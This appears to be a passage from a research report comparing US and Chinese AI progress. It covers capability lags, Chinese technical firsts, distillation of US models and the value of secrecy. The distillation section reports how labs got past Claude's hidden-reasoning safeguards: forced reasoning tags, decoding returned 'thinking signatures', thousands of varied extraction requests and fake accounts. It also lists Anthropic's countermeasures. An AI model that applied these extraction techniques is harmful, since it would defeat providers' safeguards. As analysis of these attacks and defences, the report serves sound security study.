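| GPT-5.5, building exploits | About 4 | About 4 | About 4 (ExploitBench) |
| Mythos Preview, building exploits | 4.2 | Negative | 4.2 (ExploitBench, Anthropic's test) |
| Mythos Preview, hacking overall | Over 7, still running | No public US release | Over 7, still running (Epoch's hacking index) |
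| Best US models in the July 2026 test | Over 3.5, still running | Over 3.5, still running | Over 3.5, still running (ExploitBench) |

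## Where Chinese labs moved first

Chinese labs have sometimes moved before American ones, mostly by making models cheaper to train and run or by releasing them more openly. A claimed Chinese first has to meet three conditions to count.

1. A Chinese lab published or released the work on a known date.
2. No one in the United States had shown an equivalent in public by then.
3. Other developers later used or imitated it.

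The reverse lag is the number of months from a Chinese first to the first comparable US release.

This test covers only public work, and a US lab may have had the same thing earlier in secret. That happened with R1's training recipe, which DeepSeek was the first to publish but not the first to invent. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

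### Compressed attention memory

In standard attention, each head stores its own keys and values in the key-value cache. Google researchers had already published methods in 2019 and 2023 that shrink the cache by making heads share keys and values. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), those methods perform worse than standard attention.

DeepSeek introduced another approach, multi-head latent attention, with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. It compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations, which in simplified form are:

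*c* = *W*₁*h* (stored)

*p* = rotate(*W*₂*h*) (stored)

keys = *W*₃*c*, joined with *p*

values = *W*₄*c*

Here *h* is the model's internal representation of a token, *c* is the compressed list, and *p* is a small extra key that carries the token's position. The model learns the four *W* matrices during training, so it learns what information to keep. It can recover the keys and values from *c* and *p* as needed.

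In DeepSeek-V3, *c* and *p* together contain 576 numbers, which take up 1,152 bytes per token in each layer. Standard attention would need 65,536 bytes, 57 times as much, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026).

The 57-fold saving overstates the advance, because other leading open models already shared keys and values between heads. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, compares the model's total cache per token with that of two such models. DeepSeek-V3 needs 70 KB, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B 328 KB and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 516 KB. Part of the difference comes from DeepSeek-V3 having fewer layers than either, and the saving per layer is about 3.6-fold. Still, the cache for a million tokens would take up 70 GB, compared with 328 GB for Qwen.

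Moonshot later adopted compressed attention. Kimi K3 uses it in its 24 full-attention layers, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Compressed attention therefore passes the test, but how long US labs took to match it is unknown because the leading ones rarely describe their attention designs.

DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design does not count as a case where a Chinese lab moved first. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, credits R1 with making large models of this type popular among open developers, but not with introducing the design.

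### Muon at a trillion parameters

An optimizer is the rule that turns each training signal into changes in a model's weights. For a matrix of weights, the signal is another matrix, the gradient *G*, which can be written as

*G* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ

*U* and *V* contain directions in which the weights could change, and Σ contains the strength of the signal in each direction. The optimizer Muon replaces *G* with approximately *UV*ᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal. If one direction has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, an ordinary gradient step changes the weights 100 times as much along the first. Muon changes them equally along both, so the model also learns from weak signals.

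*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) credits Muon to a 2024 post by the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues, so the method was not a Chinese first. Moonshot made it work for large language models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

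It was unclear whether Muon would work on much larger models. *Dion* (2025) estimated that on a model like Llama 3 405B, existing Muon software would repeat so much computation across chips that training would slow down. In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon. Its technical report describes a further safeguard, which shrinks the query and key weights when attention scores get too high. K2 didn't fully settle whether Muon would be efficient on a model like Llama 3 405B, because K2 divides its parameters among many small experts and so has smaller matrices.

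*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) later tested Muon on two American designs, an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters and a related one with 72 billion, and found that it matched or beat AdamW, the usual optimizer. The Chinese trillion-parameter run was therefore the first at that scale.

### Reasoning that anyone could read and download

Chinese labs were the first to release a strong reasoning model with downloadable weights and a readable chain of thought. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview had both in November 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, was the first such model to match o1's mathematics scores. Only the smaller versions released alongside R1 were built on Qwen and Llama, although Luong lists R1 itself as built on them. Open weights were not new, and American developers had released 622 open models by the end of 2025, compared with 337 from China, by Luong's count from Epoch AI's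 database.

American companies responded first to the visible reasoning. DeepSeek had shown users a full chain of thought on 20 November 2024, and Google did so in an experimental Gemini model a month later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on Reddit on 31 January 2025 that the company would show more of its models' reasoning, and credited R1 for the change. OpenAI released the fuller display on 6 February, 17 days after R1 and 2.6 months after DeepSeek's November preview, though it was still a summary rather than the raw text.

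Releasing weights took longer. Altman said in the same session that OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" about open models. OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models with full chains of thought, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025, 6.5 months after R1. Safety tests caused part of the delay. Nvidia had already published strong reasoning versions of Llama in April, trained partly on R1's answers.

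### American products built on Chinese weights

Some American companies used Chinese models directly. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer-service chatbot, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called the model very good, fast and cheap. The coding company Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, less than two months after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. After users noticed a connection between the two models, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, but said that about three-quarters of the computing power had gone into its own training.

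It is hard to say how common this is. Luong cites a rough estimate by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That seems implausible for all start-ups, since many use only OpenAI's or Anthropic's products, but it is more believable as a share of those that build on open models. In August 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which also suggests wide use, though not necessarily in products.

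### Price for a given capability

A low price is a first only if no US model offers the same capability as cheaply. R1 qualified in mathematics. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for every output token, the mix Artificial Analysis uses, the average is

(3 × 0.55 + 2.19) / 4 = $0.96

By the same measure, o1 cost $26.25, about 27 times as much as R1. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI released o3-mini at an average of $1.93. It had announced o3-mini in December, so R1 can't have prompted the model, though it may have influenced the price.

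A year later, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, but Kimi cost $1.20 and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The Chinese cost advantage was smaller against OpenAI's budget models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which had similar overall ability, on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input but only a fifth as much for cached input, which matters for agents that resend a long conversation at every step.

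The discount may also be shrinking. Morph's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a software vendor's page, lists Kimi K3 at $3 for input and $15 for output, a weighted average of $6. That is five times the price of K2.5, though K3 is a much better model.

Prices also reflect factors other than efficiency. Luong reports that several Chinese provinces have offered to cut data centres' power bills by up to half, and that the government subsidises access to models. Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, which puts pressure on profit margins.

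### Groups of agents

Some early or leading Chinese products don't count as firsts. Kling reached the public before Sora, but OpenAI had already demonstrated Sora. Kimi's long context window followed Claude's. Kimi K3 took first place in front-end coding, but this was a better result at an existing task.

Kimi's Agent Swarm, which Moonshot launched with K2.5 on 27 January 2026, is a closer case. According to Moonshot's Kimi website, a coordinating agent can divide a task among up to 100 subagents that work in parallel and make up to 1,500 tool calls in total. Moonshot says this makes some tasks up to 4.5 times faster.

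Anthropic had a product similar to Moonshot's Agent Swarm 7.5 months earlier. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead Claude agent that starts three to five subagents in parallel and combines their findings. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had already found that Claude Code passed some coding research to a subagent. Moonshot says on the Kimi website that it had the idea for Agent Swarm in June 2025, the same month Anthropic described its system.

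What may be new is how Moonshot trained the coordinator. Anthropic says it relied mainly on prompts to improve its agents' coordination, while Moonshot used reinforcement learning with three rewards:

reward = λ₁ × (starting subagents) + λ₂ × (finishing subtasks) + (quality of the result)

Without the first term, the coordinator tends to do everything itself. The second term discourages it from starting useless subagents just to earn the first reward. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality of the result counts.

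Moonshot also measures time by the slowest subagent. If the coordinator takes 2 steps and three subagents take 10, 12 and 20, the group needs 2 + 20 = 22 steps, compared with 44 if they worked one after another. Splitting up the 10-step job would not reduce the total, because the group would still have to wait for the 20-step subagent.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls Moonshot's Kimi the clearest public example of trained coordination. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their coding agents to coordinate, so either may have done it earlier. The training also hasn't given Kimi a clear speed advantage. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the largest share of its work in parallel but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

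### Efficiency or new capability

One objection is that these firsts only made existing abilities cheaper or easier to obtain. Compressed attention and Muon did not let a Chinese model do anything that American models couldn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheap for its ability but still about eight months behind the frontier. American labs can also read the Chinese papers and apply the methods on much larger clusters.

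Efficiency determines what a lab short of chips can train at all. Luong estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 33 times as much training computation as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the largest runs listed for each country in 2025. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 54 days. Zhao and colleagues put its computation at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. If training time rose in proportion, a model that used as much computation per token as Llama would have needed about 530 days on the same chips and data, and would have been out of date before it was finished.

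Most of that saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which activates only 37 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters for each token, so Chinese inventions account for only part of it. These firsts didn't extend the frontier, but they helped Chinese labs stay within months of it with fewer chips.

### Which firsts survive

A reverse lag is the number of months US labs took to match a Chinese lab. For readable reasoning, the shorter lag is for Google and the longer one is for OpenAI's summaries. For open weights, the shorter lag is for Nvidia and the longer one is for gpt-oss.

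| Candidate | Chinese release | Result | Reverse lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention | May 2024 | Survives | Unknown |
| Muon at a trillion parameters | July 2025 | Survives as a first in scale | Unknown |
| Readable chain of thought | November 2024 | Survives | 1–2.6 |
| Strong reasoning model with open weights | January 2025 | Survives | 2.6–6.5 |
| Low price for o1-level mathematics | January 2025 | Survives | 0.4, at twice R1's price |
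| Parallel groups of agents | January 2026 | Fails; Anthropic was 7.5 months earlier | None |
| Trained coordinator for agents | January 2026 | Unproven; US methods are secret | Unknown |

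## How distillation from US models affects the measured lags

American companies and officials accuse most of the leading Chinese labs of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab that distills a released model can match it sooner than a lab working independently, so distillation would shorten the measured lags. There is good evidence that Chinese labs distilled Claude on a large scale in 2026, but it is unknown how many months this saved them.

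### Four ways to learn from a stronger model

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives token *v* a probability of *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), the loss at each position in the text is

loss = Σ *p*(*v*) × ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

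where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Training makes this number as small as possible, and it reaches zero only when the two models agree. Suppose there are three possible tokens. The teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.67) + 0.1 × ln(0.5) = 0.085.

At each position, the student learns about all the alternative tokens, including those the teacher nearly chose. But the copier needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, which can contain more than 100,000 numbers per token, and both models have to split text into the same tokens. An API normally returns only the text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so outsiders usually can't use this method, though companies can use it on their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier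 labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions.

Outsiders can train on sampled answers instead. They send the teacher many prompts, save the replies, discard the bad ones and fine-tune the student to predict the rest. The loss is −ln *q*(*v*) for each token *v* the teacher generated. In the example, its average over many samples is 0.887, the earlier 0.085 plus a constant 0.802 that depends only on the teacher. Both methods therefore train the student towards the same target, but sampling needs many more replies to reach it.

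A teacher model's replies are more useful for distillation if they include its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that reasoning can contain information the final answer leaves out. In DeepSeek's experiment, a smaller Alibaba model learned more mathematics from R1's written solutions than from large-scale reinforcement learning.

This is a good reason for US labs to hide the raw reasoning, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several ways the copiers got around labs hiding it.

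- Alibaba added a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering.
- Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited the "thinking signature", a code that Claude's API returned in place of the hidden reasoning. They saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.
- One unnamed lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

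DeepSeek had also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer, according to Anthropic's February account. Reasoning written this way can be good training material even if it isn't the reasoning that produced the answer.

A copier can also have the stronger model score the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The stronger model only has to return short verdicts, so hiding its reasoning doesn't prevent this. The method is most useful for open-ended work that a program can't check. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers this way.

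### The evidence against the Chinese labs

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In February 2026, it sent a memo to the US House committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026).

The case that R1 itself was a copy is weak. Yusuf Mahmood, a policy researcher, told the same committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, and cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data. But in the Nature version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged only stray OpenAI answers among the web pages in its pretraining data. Any lab that trains on recent web pages will pick up some of this text. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not easily have copied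 the reasoning ability that made R1 famous.

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence of distillation, accusing three labs in February 2026 and seven in September. All the counts below are minimums.

| Lab | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million, May–July 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
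| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July 2026 | Hundreds in February; 5,380 in September |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | |
| Z.ai | | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 273 |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Over 1,500 |

The February report gives a combined total of about 24,000 fake accounts for the three labs, but no separate figures for DeepSeek and MiniMax. The seventh lab, SenseTime, paid resellers for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

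Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check any of this because the account records are private. Anthropic also competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter chip export controls, which it says the copying undermines. Still, its accusations are specific, and it named large companies that could contest them.

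In September, Anthropic claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic doesn't allege that this changed any benchmark score, but it could have, which is a reason to prefer tests of downloaded weights, such as CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, over tests run through the companies' own services.

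The White House has made the boldest accusation with the least public evidence. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote on 22 July that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection, and had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (reported in Nusca, *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI's growing 'industrial distillation' problem*, 2026).

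Anthropic's findings support the accusation that Moonshot copied its models, but not the claim that it copied Fable. Anthropic said in September that nearly all the requests Moonshot forwarded in the ten-day period went to Opus, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai. Moonshot also had at most 19 days to collect Fable 5's outputs before releasing Kimi K3, because Fable 5 came out 37 days earlier and was offline for 18 of those days. That might have been enough for some late fine-tuning, but not for building a model.

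All these accusations depend on account records or undisclosed intelligence. Outsiders could help check them with a fingerprint study, which would test whether a Chinese model shares a particular American model's quirks, such as unusual phrases or mistakes, more often than unrelated models do. Some users have noticed GLM-5.2 calling itself Claude, but this is weak evidence, because a model can learn to do this from web pages that quote Claude.

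The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims about Moonshot "entirely unfounded". China's Commerce Ministry also denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Several leading Chinese labs also deny distilling US models, Tom's Hardware reports. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's allegations in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

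### Which lags copying shortens

Suppose a US lab releases a model in April. A Chinese lab working alone would match it in December, but by training on the model's outputs it does so in August. In general,

score lag = time needed alone − time saved by copying

which gives 8 − 4 = 4 months. Four months is the correct score lag, because people could use an equally good Chinese model in August. The mistake would be to conclude that the Chinese lab can match any American model in four months. If the US lab had kept its model private, there would have been nothing to copy, and the Chinese lab would still have needed until December.

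Copying can begin soon after a release. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was monitoring MiniMax's distillation campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use.

Copying public models may still help a lab a little in matching restricted ones. A model that has learned from a public model is a better starting point for the lab's own reinforcement learning, and the public model may be almost as capable as the restricted one. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai turned public records of software flaws into hacking challenges. Z.ai first tried to use Fable for this work, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then had another US company's top model solve the challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.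 If Anthropic is right, the 4.2 months GLM-5.3 took to match Mythos Preview at building exploits may partly reflect copying, even though Z.ai had no access to Mythos Preview.

Exchanges can only help models that a lab finishes training afterwards. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Qwen3.7-Max came out on 19 May. If Alibaba collected its 151 million exchanges at an even pace from May to July, it had only about a fifth of them by then. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July came three months after V4 Pro, so they did not shorten that model's lag. Of the leading models, Kimi K3 is the most likely to have benefited from the exchanges in the September count, because Moonshot released it in mid-July.

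### How much text the copiers collected

A rough estimate of how much training text each lab got assumes that Claude wrote 2,000 tokens per exchange and that the lab kept them all. The last column compares the result with the size of a typical training set, taken here to be the 23 trillion tokens that Z.ai used to train GLM-4.5.

| Lab and count | Exchanges | Tokens | Share of 23 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
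| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 302 billion | 1.3% |
| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 46 billion | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek, September | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 0.1% |
| Z.ai, September | 3.4 million | 7 billion | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.001% |

Alibaba's total would be 76 billion tokens at 500 tokens per exchange and 755 billion at 5,000. Even the high figure is about 3% of the training set, so these labs could not have replaced pretraining with copied text.

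The later training stages use much less data, so copied text could make a large difference there. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges are about 29 times that number, and the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of it. In agent training, each step of a task is a separate exchange, so the same number of exchanges covers fewer tasks. At 50 steps per task, Moonshot's exchanges would cover 460,000 tasks.

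The labs also didn't use every exchange as training text. Over one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. But a lab may not need many exchanges. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer than the Chinese campaigns collected. Anthropic has also turned away business worth trillions of paid tokens because of its defences, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. The figure suggests heavy demand, although it probably includes input tokens as well as Claude's replies.

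### Do the lags show signs of copying?

If copying matters, Chinese models should do worse on held-out tests than on public ones, because copied answers mostly cover familiar kinds of task. They often do, as the PortBench scores show. In a memo before the Moonshot accusation, Kratsios claimed only that copying produces models that appear comparable "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

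But training towards public tests would produce the same pattern. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that some commentators on social media explained Kimi K3's scores this way. The American GPT-5.4 mini showed the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench. Distillation could still be the cause, because OpenAI may have distilled GPT-5.4 mini from one of its own larger models.

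The Decoder and scaling01 treated Chinese models' weak hacking results as a sign of distillation, because US models block many hacking requests. But Anthropic later reported that distilled models can gain dangerous hacking and biology skills even when the copied text contains little about those subjects. Hacking scores, whether weak or strong, therefore don't reliably show whether a model was distilled.

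Chinese progress should also have sped up when large-scale copying began. scaling01 found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power. Correcting for the index's upper limit of 100 didn't change the result. But scaling01 used the speed-up to guess when large-scale copying started, so the speed-up can't also be evidence that copying caused it.

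The speed-up doesn't appear on the ECI. The best Chinese model was 5.2 points behind when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the gap was the same when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both countries' records rose by 12.5 points between those releases. Copying may still have had an effect, because Chinese labs might have fallen further behind without it.

The gap should then have widened once US labs tightened access. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic estimates that new measures cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. KultureGeek describes how the measures work.

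1. API accounts created since 31 August can't edit certain parts of a conversation that came before Claude's reasoning, a trick that copiers had used to make Claude reveal it.
2. Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can't read reasoning from newer ones.
3. Two classifiers look for attempts to extract reasoning, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests they block.
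4. Anthropic links suspicious accounts to one another and sometimes bans them within two hours of the start of a campaign.

OpenAI has also strengthened its defences. It reports that automated attacks in its own tests recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's figures also come from its own measurements. KultureGeek points out that Anthropic can only count what distillers take from its own platform, and that they may have moved to other providers.

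The gap probably widened in the autumn, and Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek was struggling with the loss of visible reasoning. But the new restrictions are unlikely to explain much of the change yet. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro by late October, so it could have collected much of the training data before the restrictions took effect. A rebuilt Artificial Analysis index and new American models also affected the measured gap. Chinese models whose training begins after the restrictions will be a fairer test of their effect.

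### Other explanations

Chip shortages, which reportedly delayed Z.ai's releases, worsened at about the same time. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese chips are not yet a full replacement, as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do up to 50 quadrillion. The effects of distillation and chip supply are hard to separate because, as Anthropic argues, large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

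Chips could also explain the earlier narrowing. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot used banned Nvidia systems, Kimi K3 may have improved partly because Moonshot had better hardware than outsiders thought.

scaling01 suggests several other reasons for the fast Chinese progress on the Artificial Analysis index. Following is easier than going first, and the index covers visible skills that respond well to reinforcement learning. The comparison also looks at the two fastest-improving Chinese labs over a short period, so part of the result may be luck.

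Video generation shows that Chinese labs can keep up without copying Claude's text. Anthropic's and OpenAI's distillation accusations concern language models, yet Chinese labs matched Veo 3 and Sora 2 within about four months, similar to many of the lags in coding. A video lab could train on a rival's clips, but that wouldn't explain how Chinese models moved ahead of US ones.

### How many months copying saved

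No reliable estimate exists of how much copying from US models shortens the lags. scaling01 concludes that copying accounts for some of the Chinese gains but that its extent is unknown. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the gap could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. Taken literally, this would mean that copying saves three to six months, but no calculation supports the forecast, and Tom's Hardware also expects chip shortages to slow the Chinese labs.

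A proper estimate would require training the same model with and without the copied data. OpenAI ran a similar experiment on hacking skills, starting each training run from the same pretrained student model. It compared training on what users can normally see with training that also included the teacher model's exact reasoning. This can isolate the value of the hidden reasoning, but it can't show how many months a Chinese lab saved. That also depends on how quickly the lab could have produced equally good training data itself, which only the lab could know.

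## Published and withheld techniques compared

Withholding a model stops rivals from copying its outputs, but the record so far doesn't clearly show that this protects a US lead. Chinese labs typically took just under four months to show something comparable to a US product on sale, and only slightly longer for the two restricted capabilities they have matched. However, they haven't matched other restricted capabilities, and outsiders can't count the techniques that US labs have kept completely secret.

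### Four kinds of secret

An AI lab can keep four things from its rivals, and each would save them a different kind of work.

- The possibility. A rival that doesn't know a result is achievable may never try for it, or may give up too early.
- The method. A rival that knows the method can skip most of the failed experiments, but still has to train a model.
- The outputs. A rival that can query the model can train on its answers and use them as a standard to test against.
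- The weights. A rival that has the weights can run the model at once.

The table gives the position when each developer first announced its system.

| System | Possibility | Method | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Public | Published | Limited access | Withheld |
| Sora | Public | Outline published | Chosen clips only | Withheld |
| o1 | Public | General idea only | Preview on sale, most reasoning hidden | Withheld |
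| Mythos Preview | Public | Withheld | Selected organisations | Withheld |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Public | Mostly published | Public, with reasoning | Published |

In all five cases, the developer gave away the first secret. A company that wants customers and investors has good reason to do so.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, argues that methods are harder to guard than weights. Weights sit in large files on servers that a lab can lock down, while a method may exist in code, slides and the heads of everyone who has worked with it. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to give away in a conversation. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but only for running or adapting one model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards if the thief has the chips,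 data and engineers to use it.

The four kinds of secret also overlap. A model's weights reveal part of how it was built, and some methods are obvious from the product. The RAND team cites reasoning models as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer, whereas a subtle training trick may not be visible from outside.

### How a demonstration narrows the search

Suppose a lab has five plausible methods for reaching a result, can test one a month, and knows that exactly one of them works. On average, it will take three months to find the right one. If a competitor's announcement rules out three of the five, the average falls to a month and a half. Without any announcement, the lab wouldn't know that any of the methods worked, and might reasonably use its chips for something else.

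OpenAI said in its launch post for o1 that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which left other labs with fewer methods to try. DeepSeek still had to find out which version of that method worked, and it tried and abandoned process rewards and tree search.

But earlier published work pointed the same way as o1, so o1 is not a clean test of what a demonstration can do. DeepSeek had published its learning algorithm seven months before o1-preview. About three months before o1-preview, *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, named reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data as what the leading labs were working on next. Rivals therefore mostly learned from OpenAI's announcement which of several known ideas had worked.

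Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a breakthrough shows other labs that a result is within reach, so they work hard to repeat it, and compares this to the four-minute mile. It reports, from word of mouth, that Anthropic rebuilt the reasoning method behind o1 within about two weeks of the model's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic probably had most of the pieces already.

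AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a clearer case. A small academic team that knew only the broad design came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. Their system scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind published the details on the day the academics published their own system, too late to help them. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much computing power, which may explain part of the shortfall.

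### All the lags in one table

"Published" means the US lab released the method or a useful outline of it. "On sale" means the lab withheld the method but opened the product to the public, sometimes after a delay. "Restricted" means the public could not use the version that set the standard. The best US models in the July 2026 hacking test count as restricted because the testers ran them with some safeguards switched off.

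All lags are in months, and running counts go up to early November 2026. A dash means that there is no usable figure.

| Status | US system | Demonstration lag | Access lag | Score lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | GPT-3 | – | – | 18–24 (Ding's estimate) |
| Published | Sora (outline) | About 2.5 | −6 to −4.5 | – |
| On sale | GPT-4, chat | 7 (Baidu's claim) | 14 | 14–18 |
| On sale | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, general ability | – | – | 3.8–8.0 |
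| On sale | GPT-5.4 Pro, general ability | – | – | Over 5.3 (to mid-August) |
| On sale | o1-preview | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| On sale | Full o1 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.3–7.2 |
| On sale | o3 | 10.5–13.2 | 6.7–9.4 | 6.7–9.4 |
| On sale | Veo 3, video with sound | About 4 | About 4 | About 4 for artistry |
| On sale | Sora 2 | 3–4.5 | 3–4.5 | 3–4.5 |
| On sale | Gemini Omni Flash, video | At most 2.4 | At most 2.4 | At most 2.4 |
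| On sale | GPT-4o, image generation | 1–4 | 1–4 | – |
| On sale | Nano Banana, images | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | – |
| On sale | Claude, 100,000 tokens | 5 | 4 | – |
| On sale | GPT-4 Turbo, 128,000 tokens | −1 | Under 1 | 7 |
| On sale | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1 million tokens | 1 | 2–9 | – |
| On sale | GPT-5.5, reasoning over long documents | At most 3 | At most 3 | At most 3 |
| On sale | GPT-4V, image understanding | 5–10 | −1 to 4 | 4–11 (developers' scores) |
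| On sale | GPT-4o, image understanding | 7 | 7 | Under 1 in Chinese, at most 11 in English |
| On sale | GPT-5, image understanding | Under 1 | Under 1 | – |
| On sale | Claude Opus 4.8, image understanding | At most 1.6 | At most 1.6 | – |
| On sale | GPT-4o, voice | At most 5 | 1–4 | – |
| On sale | Claude, computer use | Under 1 to 3 | 3 | 3 (developers' scores) |
| On sale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coding | 3–9 | 3–9 | 3–9 (developers' scores) |
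| On sale | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code | 4.5 | 4.5–5 | 4.5 public (developers' scores), at most 8.4 held-out |
| On sale | Claude Opus 4.5, coding | At most 4.8 | At most 4.8 | 4.8 |
| On sale | Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 2–3 | 2–3 | Over 4 |
| On sale | Claude Fable 5, front-end coding | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| On sale | Claude Opus 5.5, terminal tasks | 1 | 1 | 1 public, over 1 mostly private |
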